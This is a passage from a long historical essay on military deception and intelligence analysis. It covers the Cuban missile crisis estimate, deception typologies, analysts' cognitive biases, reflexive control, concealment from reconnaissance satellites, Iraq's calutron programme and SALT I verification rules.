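According to Hansen, the Soviets and Cubans deliberately passed accurate information about the deployment to anti-Castro organisations and their newspapers in the United States, especially in Miami, knowing that the CIA did not find these groups credible. Between June and September, Cuban intelligence also intercepted some 17,000 letters in which Cubans told friends and relatives in the United States about Soviet troops and missiles. It let the letters through in late September, expecting the CIA to ignore them.

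Hansen tells all this as fact, but his notes trace both the leaks and the letters to a single 1998 article by Domingo Amuchastegui, a former Cuban intelligence officer. The judgement that the strategy was "highly effective" is also Amuchastegui's. Hansen warns in another note that this was the only account any former Cuban intelligence officer had published. He has better evidence for the handwritten plan, the winter clothing and the false cargo declarations. It comes from Gribkov, historians who worked in Soviet archives and, for the declarations, American intercepts. Gribkov may flatter his own side's work, but he was in a position to know about it.

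Amuchastegui could have known what his service released, but he was less well placed to know what the CIA did with it. Absher says it is "just not true" that the CIA ignored reports from exile circles and refugees, and he counts some of them among the best it had. He was defending his old office, but Lehman's review, written decades before Hansen's article, supports him. According to the review, agents and refugees had sent in many garbled reports by mid-August, but analysts could still use them to locate construction areas and identify some of the equipment.

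The dates also limit how much the letters could have helped American intelligence. Cubans wrote them over a period that fell mostly before the first SS-4s arrived, so many of the missiles they mentioned were probably anti-aircraft missiles, if they weren't rumours. And the letters reached Miami after American intelligence had made its main mistake, on 19 September.

The evidence is stronger that reports from Cuba lost their credibility without anyone planning it. Refugees had been describing missile bases and submarines on the island long before there were any. In July, a CIA memorandum justified more U-2 flights partly on the ground that earlier ones had conclusively disproved these reports. Other informants described Chinese troops, Mongolians and weapons hidden in caves. By the time someone saw a real ballistic missile, the CIA had spent months finding such reports to be false.

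A well-meant instruction from John McCone, the director of the CIA, made this worse. In May 1962 he told his analysts to check reports against aerial photographs whenever a photograph could settle the matter. They took this to mean that they should not publish anything the photographs had not confirmed, including refugees' reports of missiles.

### The estimate of 19 September

On 19 September the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a joint Special National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), better known as SNIE 85-3-62. Absher's office, headed by Sherman Kent, had drafted it and concluded that the main purpose of the build-up was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it.

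"The Military Buildup in Cuba", a US intelligence estimate, was issued on 19 September 1962, eleven days after the first SS-4 missiles reached the island. It said that the Soviet Union could gain "considerable military advantage" from medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Cuba, or from a submarine base there, and that the submarine base was more likely. But it concluded that either would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would show a far greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had shown before.

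The Soviet assurances seem to have had little influence on the estimate. Its conclusions mention the TASS statement only as likely to make Castro's position look more secure. The drafters reasoned from past Soviet caution and from what they thought Khrushchev must know about American feeling. As in 1944, the target of the deception already had its own reasons to believe what the Soviets wanted it to believe.

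McCone disagreed with his analysts, and between 10 and 23 August he repeatedly warned the President and senior officials that the Soviets might be bringing ballistic missiles into Cuba. The anti-aircraft missiles were not protecting airfields, so he concluded that they were there to stop the Americans from seeing what came next. Before the estimate went out, Kent asked everyone on his staff for an opinion, including the most junior analyst, and Absher recalls that nobody supported McCone. Kent said the President already knew that Khrushchev was "a son-of-a-bitch", so they could not tell him to expect missiles on that basis alone.

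McCone was right about the missiles, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Absher credits him with understanding the purpose of the anti-aircraft sites. The CIA's *Cuba 1962* (1964), a long study of the physical evidence, suggests otherwise. It found that the Soviets had spread the sites evenly to defend the whole island, with no extra protection for the ballistic missiles, and that the sites did not work together as a system until 27 October. If the Soviets had meant them to stop U-2s from photographing the missiles' arrival, they would have had the defences ready first.

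### Thirty-nine days without photographs

The anti-aircraft missiles still helped hide the ballistic missiles without being fired. On 8 September the Chinese Nationalists lost a U-2 over mainland China. Two days later Secretary of State Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, questioned the need to fly over Cuba at all. Rusk feared a repeat of the 1960 crisis, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2. The officials compromised on short flights, which in practice stayed about 25 miles off the coast, too far out to show what was happening inland. Bad weather stopped some of these flights.

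As a result, no U-2 flew over the interior of Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. The Soviets delivered their medium-range missiles to the sites during these weeks.

Absher believes that he and most of his colleagues did not know about the gap. They assumed that the aircraft had been flying and had found nothing. A CIA missile expert assured Kent that the suspicious reports had all been checked against photographs, but Absher points out that there were no photographs to check them against. An official from the photographic centre had told Kent about the lack of coverage. Kent replied that it was "another ball game" in which they should not get involved.

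Three reports from this period were good:

- An agent described a restricted zone in Pinar del Río province, in the west, and named the four towns around it. One was San Cristóbal. He wrote that there was secret work at a farm there, "believed to be concerned with missiles". He sent this in invisible writing by ordinary international mail on 15 September, and the CIA distributed it on 18 September.
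- Castro's personal pilot boasted to an acquaintance on 9 September that Cuba had mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets. The acquaintance was a CIA agent, and his report went out on 20 September.
- A refugee had seen twenty trucks with long trailers in Havana on the night of 12 September. He drew the outline of what they carried and then picked out the SS-4 from a set of photographs. The CIA distributed his report on 27 September.

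The first report arrived a day before the estimate was issued, but by then the draft had been through nearly all its reviews. The second and third reports arrived too late for the estimate.

McCone had left Washington on 23 August for his wedding and honeymoon. When he came back a month later, he asked for a map of what the U-2s had covered since 5 September, and one witness said McCone "nearly came out of his chair" when he saw it. On 3 October he told Rusk and the others that he could not rule out offensive missiles in Cuba. On 9 October the responsible committee approved flights over the interior, with the San Cristóbal area as the first priority. Weather delayed the flight until 14 October, when Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes. They showed SS-4 sites under construction.

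The Americans learned from the agent's letter where to look, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Havana had discredited every human source. The report had its effect about four weeks late, mostly because of the weather and the dispute over flights.

### What stayed hidden, and for how long

Anadyr worked as a way of getting troops and weapons across the Atlantic. The plan had called for 50,874 men, and by late October about 41,900 had arrived. American intelligence thought there were about a quarter as many.

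The Soviets hid the nuclear warheads even better. The first shipment arrived on 4 October. According to Absher, the Americans did not see any warheads in Cuba until they re-examined their photographs after the crisis. Besides the warheads for the big missiles, the Soviets had warheads there for coastal defence missiles and for twelve short-range Luna rockets, which Soviet troops could have used against an American landing. Absher thinks that the United States was two or three days from bombing and invading Cuba when Khrushchev gave way on 28 October. If he is right, the most successful part of the deception was also the most dangerous for both sides, because weapons that the Americans didn't know about could not deter them from landing.

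*Cuba 1962* found, however, that the Soviets made "no appreciable effort" to keep American aircraft from detecting the missiles while deploying them. An SS-4 launcher stood on a large concrete slab, surrounded by missiles, fuel trucks, buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable. The sites had no fences, and Cuban woods were too thin to cover them. The crews stretched nets and tarpaulins over the missiles and daubed them with mud or paint only after Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. Concealment thus lapsed at the last stage of the missiles' journey, although Soviet manuals had insisted for decades that it be continuous.

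CIA analysts offered two explanations after the crisis. *Cuba 1962* suggests that Soviet leaders thought an American military reaction very unlikely and so did not much mind being found out. A companion CIA study, *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, adds that Moscow apparently judged the large intermediate-range sites impossible to camouflage from the air. On this view, Khrushchev relied on security and misleading statements to deceive the Americans, but "without counting on it". Both explanations are inferences by outsiders who assumed that the Soviets had thought the matter through. Hansen's account allows for a simpler explanation, that nobody effectively challenged Biryuzov and Rashidov when they said the missiles could be hidden.

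The United States discovered the missiles before the deployment was complete, so Khrushchev lost the chance to present Kennedy with a finished base. The CIA estimated that the Soviets would have finished the medium-range sites in about mid-November and the intermediate-range ones in about mid-December. The intermediate-range SS-5 missiles never reached Cuba. The medium-range SS-4s were closer to being usable than these dates suggest, because crews could have fired some of them from unfinished sites. By 28 October the CIA believed that all 24 launchers were operational. Hansen, using Gribkov's figures, says that only about half of the 36 missiles were ready for fuelling and that none had been programmed for flight.

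### Could the analysts have seen it sooner?

In February 1963 the President's board of intelligence advisers called the affair a "near-total intelligence surprise" and blamed analysts' assessment of the warning signs. Hansen points out that the board's ten-page report never mentions denial and deception, which American intelligence had not yet begun to study systematically. He thinks analysts trained to expect deception could probably have uncovered the missiles "long before" Heyser's flight.

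Kent had given a very different answer in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argued that no intelligence service can be sure of predicting what a foreign government will do, and that his staff had weighed the little evidence they had with open minds. The CIA's inspector general had found eight reports, among a thousand or more, that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or possibly three of them should have "stopped the clock", but said that none of these was available in time. He also rejected warning of the worst, because he thought an audience that hears only worst cases will either stop listening or be frightened into a bad decision.

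Kent's main explanation was that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". The estimators had expected the United States to react strongly to missiles in Cuba and had assumed that Khrushchev would expect it too. They were right about the American reaction, and Kent took some comfort from that. But an introduction in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the CIA's collection of his essays, calls the estimate one of the "greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence.

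Kent's reasoning looks better in light of what happened in Moscow. Mikoyan doubted that the operation could stay secret or that the Americans would accept the missiles. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Khrushchev that the missiles would cause "a political explosion in the United States". So two of the most experienced men in the Soviet leadership saw the risk much as Kent's staff did. But Kent had also argued that a leader's choices are predictable partly because he has to discuss them with his advisers, and Khrushchev discussed this one with his and then ignored their advice.

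Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that Kent and his colleagues knew about the usual mental traps and fell into them anyway. They assumed Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro, and Smith finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone tested this assumption. They in effect imagined a Soviet leader who thought like a Western politician. They also seem to have missed Khrushchev's way around the danger, which was that operational missiles would deter an American attack. Smith wants analysts to write down their assumptions and test the evidence against several explanations, because being aware of the traps doesn't prevent mistakes. He admits it is debatable whether this would have changed anyone's mind about Khrushchev.

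Smith also notes that Kent never suggests that Soviet deception had misled his staff. Hansen would presumably take this as proof of how little they understood the deception. It could also mean that deception mattered less to the estimate than Hansen supposes, and the estimate's reliance on precedent supports this second reading.

Kent's defence is strong up to 19 September but weak for the weeks after it. He wrote that September's aerial photography "made fools of ground observers" by proving their reports wrong. But the last flight over the interior that month was on 5 September, before the first SS-4 had landed, so it could not have disproved anything people saw afterwards. Kent also doubted that a revised estimate in early October would have prompted urgent government action. He may have been right, but McCone was then trying to get approval for a flight, and it would have helped him if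 the estimators had admitted they were no longer sure.

Hansen's claim is also too strong. "Long before" can mean a few weeks at most, because there were no ballistic missiles in Cuba until 8 September and, by Absher's chronology, work on the San Cristóbal sites began only in the middle of the month. The analysts also didn't need training to see that the Soviets were hiding something. They knew about the false declarations and the night convoys, but the Soviets would have hidden anti-aircraft missiles in much the same way, so the secrecy didn't show which kind of weapon was in the crates. Someone alert to deception might have done more good by asking when an aircraft had last photographed the places that the refugees and agents were describing. McCone asked for the coverage map after he returned on 23 September, and he had approval for the flights sixteen days later.

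## How deception works on the analyst

The German High Command in 1944 and the CIA's estimators in 1962 both had some evidence against their forecasts and discounted it. In the late 1970s, American researchers began to ask whether such cases followed general rules. With CIA funding, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) approached the question through history, psychology and mathematics in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*.

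In the opening essay, Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig define deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. A lie deceives only if someone believes it. The deceiver aims first to shape what the target believes, then to influence what the target does, and finally to benefit from it. Historians often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first aim. The Soviet display at Yukhnov in 1942 achieved the first two but gained the Soviets little.

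### Hiding the real and showing the false

Barton Whaley, an American researcher who had spent years collecting cases of surprise in war, published a general theory in 1982. He classified deceptions by what the deceiver does to the evidence, which is either to hide something real or to show something false. Bell and Whaley (1991), in *Cheating and Deception*, a book first published in 1982, present this as a theory of cheating in general. Pappa and Dirie (2025), who use it in work on computer security, call the two halves dissimulating and simulating. There are three ways of doing each:

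- Masking makes the real thing invisible, as the Soviets did before Stalingrad when they covered heavy equipment on railway wagons with tarpaulins.
- Repackaging disguises it as something else. In 1941 the Germans passed off their build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain.
- Dazzling confuses the observer so that he can't pick out the real thing. In February 1942 two German warships sailed through the English Channel undetected because the Germans were jamming the British coastal radar.
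- Mimicking copies something real. For several years German military intelligence controlled all the Allied agents in Holland and kept up their radio contact with London.
- Inventing creates something that never existed. In Operation Mincemeat, in 1943, the British let the Germans find a corpse dressed as a courier and carrying false invasion plans.
- Decoying draws attention elsewhere. When British bombers attacked the German rocket centre at Peenemünde in 1943, the British convinced the air defences that Berlin was the target, and the German fighters went the wrong way.

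Whaley's "decoying" differs from the usual military sense of "decoy". A dummy tank is a decoy in the usual sense, but in Whaley's terms building one is mimicking, and it counts as decoying only if the tank draws attention away from something else. The categories are easy to confuse. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project against Russian disinformation, gives as an example of masking the Belarusian leader Alexander Lukashenko's claim that Western armies were at his borders. The claim distracted attention from protests, so by Whaley's definitions it looks more like decoying.

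The scheme is a useful checklist for planners and for analysts who want to know what they might be missing, but it doesn't explain why targets believe what they see.

### Confusing the target or convincing him

Daniel and Herbig classify deceptions by their effect on the target. Their "A-type" deception, for ambiguity, makes the target less sure of what is going to happen. This can help the deceiver because the target may put off a decision while he waits for more information, or spread his forces thinly to cover every possibility.

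Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of June 1944, included many deceptions of this kind. The Allies threatened to invade Scandinavia, several parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these more plausible than others, but together the threats helped keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that Hitler needed in France. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, Plan Barclay confused the Germans about timing as well as place. The British prepared sham invasions elsewhere in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone them.

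"M-type" (misleading) deception makes the target more certain of something false. The clearest case is Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack, as Hitler had issued to earlier victims. This expectation seems to have arisen from international rumour, and Hitler then reinforced it. Whaley, quoted by Daniel and Herbig, writes that it made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". M-type deception offers the deceiver more, because the target may concentrate his forces in the wrong place. But it is harder to achieve, because prudent commanders rarely rely entirely on one forecast.

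Most real cases lie between A-type and M-type deception. Operation Fortitude South was meant to convince the Germans that Normandy was only a preliminary to a larger landing at the Pas de Calais. Daniel and Herbig place the operation about three-quarters of the way towards complete misdirection. Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure the main landing would come at Calais, but they still kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. An M-type deception that fails to convince the target may still confuse it, and so turn into an A-type one.

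An analyst facing an A-type deception knows he is uncertain, but one facing a successful M-type deception thinks he understands the situation and has little reason to look further.

### Magruder's principle and Operation Kremlin

Reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one. American analysts call this Magruder's principle, after the Confederate general John B. Magruder. In 1862 he marched his small force about in view of a much larger Union army, whose commander already tended to believe he was outnumbered.

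Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote the essay on perception in Daniel and colleagues' collection, explains that reinforcing a target's belief is easier than changing it because it leaves the deceiver more margin for error. A deceiver's messages often arrive garbled or in a context he didn't foresee. A target who already believes the false story will fit a misunderstood message into it or ignore the message, with little harm to the plan. If the deceiver needs to change the target's mind, the same misunderstanding may ruin the plan.

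The usual example from the Eastern Front is Operation Kremlin, a German deception. In the summer of 1942 Germany intended to attack in the south, in the offensive that led to Stalingrad, but on 29 May the High Command ordered Army Group Center to resume the attack on Moscow as soon as possible. The order gave armoured forces the same missions as in the previous autumn, so it could have looked genuine even to an officer who knew it was a sham. Most officers didn't know it was a sham. The Luftwaffe flew more reconnaissance around Moscow, interrogators received lists of questions about the city's defences, and regiments received sealed packets of Moscow maps.

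Stalin and his staff already expected the main German attack to be aimed at Moscow. Marshal Vasilevskiy later said they had considered an attack from Kursk towards Voronezh, farther south, possible, but had thought its final objective would still be Moscow. In November, with the Germans fighting in Stalingrad, Stalin was still saying the main aim of their summer offensive had been to encircle Moscow.

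Kremlin fits Magruder's principle well, but that is weak evidence that the deception worked. Soviet writers insisted after the war that it had failed. If Stalin's belief really survived five months of fighting in the south, he may have held it in May without the German deception. He may also have had political reasons to say in November that the Germans had failed to take Moscow. Daniel and Herbig admit that deceptions that reinforce a belief are generally hard to judge, because nobody can be sure what the target would have thought otherwise. The Germans also didn't know what Stalin expected, so they satisfied the principle by luck.

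### When the deceiver has to change a mind

Sometimes the real target is also the obvious one, so the deceiver has no helpful belief to reinforce. Sicily was so plainly the next Allied objective after North Africa that the British had to make the Germans consider somewhere else. Mincemeat's false plans pointed to Sardinia. Hitler initialled the intelligence report on them and then immediately changed his orders, and the Germans spread their forces more thinly.

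Daniel and Herbig connect this with experiments in which people changed their minds most readily when they received a lot of contradictory information in a short time. Heuer likewise advises a deceiver to begin with evidence strong enough to force the target to take the new idea seriously, then quickly add supporting details. If the details come first, the target may have misread or forgotten them by the time the strong evidence arrives.

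The target's state of mind also affects how well deception works. Daniel and Herbig cite the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who found that people hold on to their expectations both when they are relaxed and when they are under great time pressure. They are more open to contrary evidence when they face an important decision and have time to think about it. Analysts normally work best in this state, but it also gives a deceiver the best chance of changing their minds.

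### Why small changes go unnoticed

Heuer argues that people use their expectations to build a picture of what is in front of them. In one experiment he describes, psychologists flashed playing cards on a screen, including some trick cards such as red spades and black hearts. People recognised the normal cards faster and more accurately than the trick ones. They improved at the trick cards once they knew about them, but never became as good as they were at the normal ones. If analysts are similar, telling them to expect anomalies will help only partly.

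Another experiment used a series of drawings in which a man's face gradually turns into a woman's figure. Seen on its own, one of the middle drawings is equally likely to look like either. People who viewed the series from one end still saw in that drawing whichever image they had started with. German jamming of British radar in 1942 had a similar effect. The Germans increased it gradually, and the British scientist R. V. Jones admitted that his side had become used to it without noticing how strong it was.

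Heuer also cites an experiment in which people watched blurred photographs of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, slowly come into focus. Those who started with a more blurred version, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a clearer picture before they could recognise it. Heuer argues that they had formed an early guess and were fitting the new details to it. This is worrying for intelligence analysts, who study a problem from its vaguest stage and receive new evidence in small pieces. An official review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War found that American analysts had often hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before, rather than reconsidering all the evidence together.

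These experiments support Heuer's argument only by analogy, because recognising a picture takes seconds, while an intelligence staff has weeks, written records and colleagues who may disagree. Heuer calls the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. He also has one result from real analysts, a test in which nearly a thousand people from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency answered general knowledge questions and said how sure they were of each answer. The median analyst was right 76 percent of the time when 100 percent sure, and 63 percent of the time when 90 percent sure. The questions came from an almanac, so the test measures how well analysts know the limits of their knowledge, not how well they do their jobs.

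Missing evidence is also easy to overlook. Experimenters showed car mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the diagram left out three of its seven main branches, the mechanics should have assigned all those cases to "other problems", but they assigned only about half. Absher's colleagues made a similar mistake over the missing U-2 photographs in 1962. Heuer concludes that a deceiver is safer leaving something out than adding a false detail.

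### Why discredited evidence keeps its influence

Heuer claims that a false report can go on influencing an analyst after he learns that it was false. If a service discovers that the enemy controls one of its agents, it may reject everything the agent reported and still keep the picture of the enemy that his reports helped to form.

He relies mainly on *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), which reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and the experimenters told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. Even after the experimenters explained this, the students' impressions of their own ability partly survived, and so did those formed by people who had only watched.

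Heuer suggests that people invent a cause for what they have been told and keep believing in that cause after they learn the information was false. One student credited her apparent success at telling real suicide notes from fake ones to her empathy and to reading a novelist who had killed himself. These still seemed good reasons to think she had a talent for the task after she learned that her score meant nothing. An analyst might likewise explain a false report about an enemy attack by working out why the enemy would want to attack there, and still believe that reasoning after the report is discredited.

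Anderson, Lepper and Ross noted that the early work dealt with beliefs about a person's abilities, and asked whether more general theories also survive when their evidence is discredited, which is closer to the analyst's problem. Later researchers have mostly studied what they call the continued influence effect, using invented news stories. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard version, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then read that they did not. The correction usually reduces their use of the false explanation, but often not to the level of people who never read it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a similar result with a story about a company accused of polluting a waterworks.

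The effect is less reliable for judgments about people. In *Did he or didn't he?*, one of three experiments found that a withdrawn accusation still slightly damaged someone's reputation, but the other two found no lasting effect, and the combined result was inconclusive. This casts some doubt on Heuer's original evidence, which was also about judgments of people, though mostly people judging themselves. His conclusion for intelligence work has held up better. An analyst who asks why the enemy is massing troops in a certain place is looking for the cause of an event, as the readers of the warehouse story were.

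It is uncertain how complete the effect is in practice. Reports in real intelligence work are seldom discredited as thoroughly as those in a laboratory, and Heuer thinks this makes their influence last longer, because an analyst can argue that a controlled agent was telling the truth this time. But *Vaccination against misinformation* found that warning people beforehand reduced the effect, whereas warnings did little in the experiments Heuer cites on other biases.

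### Reflexive control

Soviet theorists approached the same subject from the deceiver's side. In the 1960s Vladimir Lefebvre developed the theory of reflexive control, which he defined as one adversary giving the other the grounds for making a decision. The target still thinks he is choosing freely. The standard illustration comes from the Uncle Remus stories, in which Brer Rabbit begs the fox not to throw him into the briar patch, which is where he wants to go.

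Lefebvre called the theory reflexive control because each side reflects the other in its thinking. A commander has a picture of the situation and an idea of how his enemy sees it, which may include how the enemy thinks the commander sees it. To control the enemy's decision, he has to know what the enemy will conclude from a given set of facts. He can then supply false facts or try to influence the enemy's goals or methods of reasoning. Changing goals goes further than the usual idea of deception, which is mostly about facts.

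The theory of reflexive control probably adds little that anyone can test. Daniel and Herbig's three aims already cover a false belief that leads to a harmful decision. Later Russian writers stretched the term further. Colonel S. A. Komov listed eleven methods, including overloading the enemy with contradictory information, exhausting him with useless work, intimidating him and turning him against his allies. This covers most of what one side in a conflict might do to the other's mind. Many Russian writers also call the American Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan, a classic case of reflexive control, because it led the Soviet Union to spend heavily on a similar system. But a costly decision doesn't prove that the opponent planned it. The theory can't be disproved if any bad decision counts as a case of reflexive control, and some Western critics have called it pseudoscientific.

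A narrower version of reflexive control could be tested, most easily in wargames. The planners would write down in advance which decision they expected, and someone would compare it with what the target did and with what he had been likely to do anyway. Without such tests, reflexive control is more useful as a way of planning, because the deceiver has to decide what he wants the enemy to do before choosing what to show him. The deceiver also needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's commanders. F. Chausov, another Russian theorist, warned that the greatest danger comes when the enemy works out the plan, because he then knows what the deceiver wants him to do.

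### The deceiver's own problems

A deceiver controls only some of what the target sees. According to Daniel and Herbig, a false signal may arrive as the deceiver intended, but it may also become garbled on the way, or the target may misinterpret it, dismiss it or never receive it. The target also collects evidence that the deceiver did not send.

The British came close to full control in Britain because it was an island, they had turned the whole German spy network, and German air reconnaissance was declining. In the Mediterranean, independent German agents continued to report what they saw and heard, so deception there was less precise. An Allied planner wrote in September 1944 that the enemy would act on information from one source only if at least one other confirmed it. Each extra channel therefore makes a false story more convincing, but the deceiver must also keep it consistent with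 the others.

The easiest way to keep a story consistent is to make most of it true, and one deception expert estimated that 80 to 90 percent should be. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, the British explained the build-up at Gibraltar as help for Malta. That story worked well, but their feigned threats to Norway and northern France convinced few. The story also has to match what the target thinks the deceiver can do. Operation Cockade failed in 1943 partly because the Germans thought the forces in Britain were too small to invade. For Fortitude the following year, the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available and invented enough to double that number.

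A deceiver also needs to know whether his story is working. The British could often read the German reaction in decoded messages, and John Bevan, who ran their deception organisation, fully credited this with keeping the more complicated stories going. The Allies had expected Fortitude to collapse soon after the landings, but they kept it up for nearly two months because they saw that the Germans still feared an attack at Calais. Few deceivers have had such good feedback, and a target who discovers the deception can send back false signs that he believes it.

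Keeping a deception secret means misleading one's own side too. Hans von Greiffenberg, a German general who reviewed his army's experience for the Americans after the war, considered this a normal by-product of deception. It can be useful, as it was with the officers who believed Operation Kremlin was real, but it also causes confusion. During Cockade, Lieutenant General Frederick Morgan, who was planning the invasion of Europe, wrote in exasperation, "for pity's sake, tell me who tells who what and when". Planners can also mislead themselves. Heuer notes that after many meetings about a false message, they tend to overestimate how clear it will be to an enemy who wasn't there.

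Daniel and Herbig conclude that deception almost always benefits the side that tries it. They argue that the deceiver is probably no worse off if the target ignores or misreads a false signal, and that a target who suspects a trick still has to spend time on it. They may be too optimistic. Heuer points out in the same collection that a deception the target sees through might be worse than none, because it could draw attention to the plan it was meant to protect.

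A target that exposes a deception doesn't necessarily learn what is true. Daniel and Herbig cite Whaley's survey of ten cases in which secret plans apparently fell into enemy hands. The enemy believed all five planted plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases is a small sample, but there is similar evidence from 1944, when the Germans exposed the 5th Guards Tank Army's dummies but this didn't lead them to the real tanks.

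## Exploiting what is known about the other side's sensors

A deceiver does better if he knows how the target collects information. In 1944 the Soviets could only guess how their dummy army near Kishinev would look to a German camera. During the Cold War the superpowers watched each other largely through satellites and listening stations, and each side could learn the routines and limits of the other's systems.

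A sensor's schedule is the easiest thing to exploit. The observed state stops work and covers up for the minutes when the sensor is observing, and the other side gets a genuine photograph of an empty yard. If the state also knows how much detail the sensor can resolve, it knows what it can safely leave in the open and how good a decoy has to be. A state that knows which signals the other side records can stop sending them, encode them or send false ones. It can also exploit what the other side's analysts consider normal by doing the work in an unusual way or making the preparations look routine.

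### Satellite passes and the KH-11 manual

A reconnaissance satellite in low orbit passes over a target within minutes, and anyone who has tracked it can calculate when it will return. The CIA took advantage of this when it tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship called the Glomar Explorer. According to a book quoted in *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, a November 1978 newspaper article, the crew lowered a steel cable through the opening in the hull only when Soviet satellites were out of photographic range.

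These precautions work only against satellites that the observed side recognises as cameras. Early American reconnaissance satellites recorded their pictures on film, and The Space Review notes that days or weeks could pass before anyone on the ground saw them. The KH-11, first launched in December 1976, transmitted its pictures by radio. When a journalist at *Aviation Week* worked out what it was, an American official named Jones asked him to hold the story. AmericaSpace's *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week's Decision to Sit on One Cold War Blockbuster Led to Another* (2016) reports that Jones told him intercepted Soviet conversations showed the Soviets took the KH-11 for an advanced weather satellite, so they left missile silos open and new aircraft uncovered when it passed. His account suggests that they usually took more care with satellites they knew about.

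William Kampiles, who had held a low-ranking CIA job in 1977, stole the satellite's manual and sold it to the Soviets for $3,000. He was convicted on 17 November 1978, at age 23 (Zimmer, 1978, *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage*). Leslie Dirks, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, testified at the trial that he had supervised the manual's preparation in 1976. He explained that it was for people who used the photographs (Zimmer, 1978, *CIA Official Testifies at Spy Trial*). They needed to know what the system could do, and anyone trying to hide from it needed the same information.

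Less than a week after the verdict, unnamed sources told the press that the Soviets had been moving some weapons out of the camera's range when the satellite passed over certain points. Many intelligence specialists blamed the manual. The sources' account fits Jones's story well, but the evidence is thin because Jones wanted to persuade a journalist to keep quiet, and the sources didn't say publicly which weapons had moved or how often.

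The loss was probably limited, because many important targets can't move. A crew can close a silo's doors before a pass, but analysts can still count the silo. The first strategic arms agreements mainly limited launchers. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile specialist who helped negotiate the agreements, told a closed Senate hearing that launchers were easier to monitor than missiles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the hearing as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

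### Iraq's calutrons

A state can also benefit from analysts' expectations without stealing any secrets. Before the 1991 Gulf War, most Western experts thought Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb with centrifuges, which spin fast to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report written after the war, describes how American analysts discounted calutrons, which do the same job with electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and judged them slow and inefficient. But Iraq was working on both methods. It had improved the electromagnetic one and built three sites for it.

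After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes. Iraq stated on 19 April 1991 that it had no banned nuclear materials. Eight days later, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, it admitted to what it had reported to international inspectors before the war, plus a peaceful research programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called Iraq's fuller declaration of 7 July "inaccurate and incomplete". Between June and September, inspectors uncovered two industrial-scale electromagnetic plants.

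Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimated that the whole nuclear programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and might have cost $5–10 billion over ten years. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

The Americans had suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, and they were right about the centrifuges, but they missed the second method, calutrons, and the scale of the effort. Successful concealment partly explains this, but there is little sign that Iraq chose calutrons because it knew Western analysts dismissed them. It may have preferred an old technology it could master. Calutrons use a lot of electricity, which can reveal them, but an analyst who has ruled them out has less reason to ask why a plant needs the power. In 2003 the Americans made the opposite error and credited Iraq with weapons it no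 longer had.

### Rules against hiding

Inspectors could enter Iraqi plants because Iraq had lost a war. The United States and the Soviet Union had no inspectors to rely on when they signed two agreements in 1972, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each side was to check the other with what both texts call "national technical means of verification", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Some proposals for agreements on AI have since borrowed the phrase, which The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls a euphemism.

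Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same rules. Each side may use its national technical means in a manner consistent with international law. Neither may interfere with the other's or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", but neither has to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

This last provision let each side keep covering whatever it already covered. An observer who saw a new roof over a silo therefore had to ask whether the practice was new, whether it was meant to hide something, and whether it affected anything the treaty limited. The two governments took such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private in Geneva.

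Both sides complained about covers over silos. A State Department report of July 1979, printed with the Senate hearing, describes the disputes from the American side. In early 1977 the Americans saw a large net over a test silo the Soviets were converting and objected that it could hide a change in the silo's dimensions, which the agreement limited. The Soviets replied that the rule didn't apply to this work, but later removed the net.

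The Soviets objected to shelters that the Americans put over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. Until 1972 the shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet, but from 1973 the Americans used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve stood over silos at any time, for up to four weeks each. The Americans said the shelters were only for protection from the weather. They reduced the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and, when the Soviets still objected, stopped using them in May 1979. Graybeal thought this was the Soviets' only legitimate complaint.

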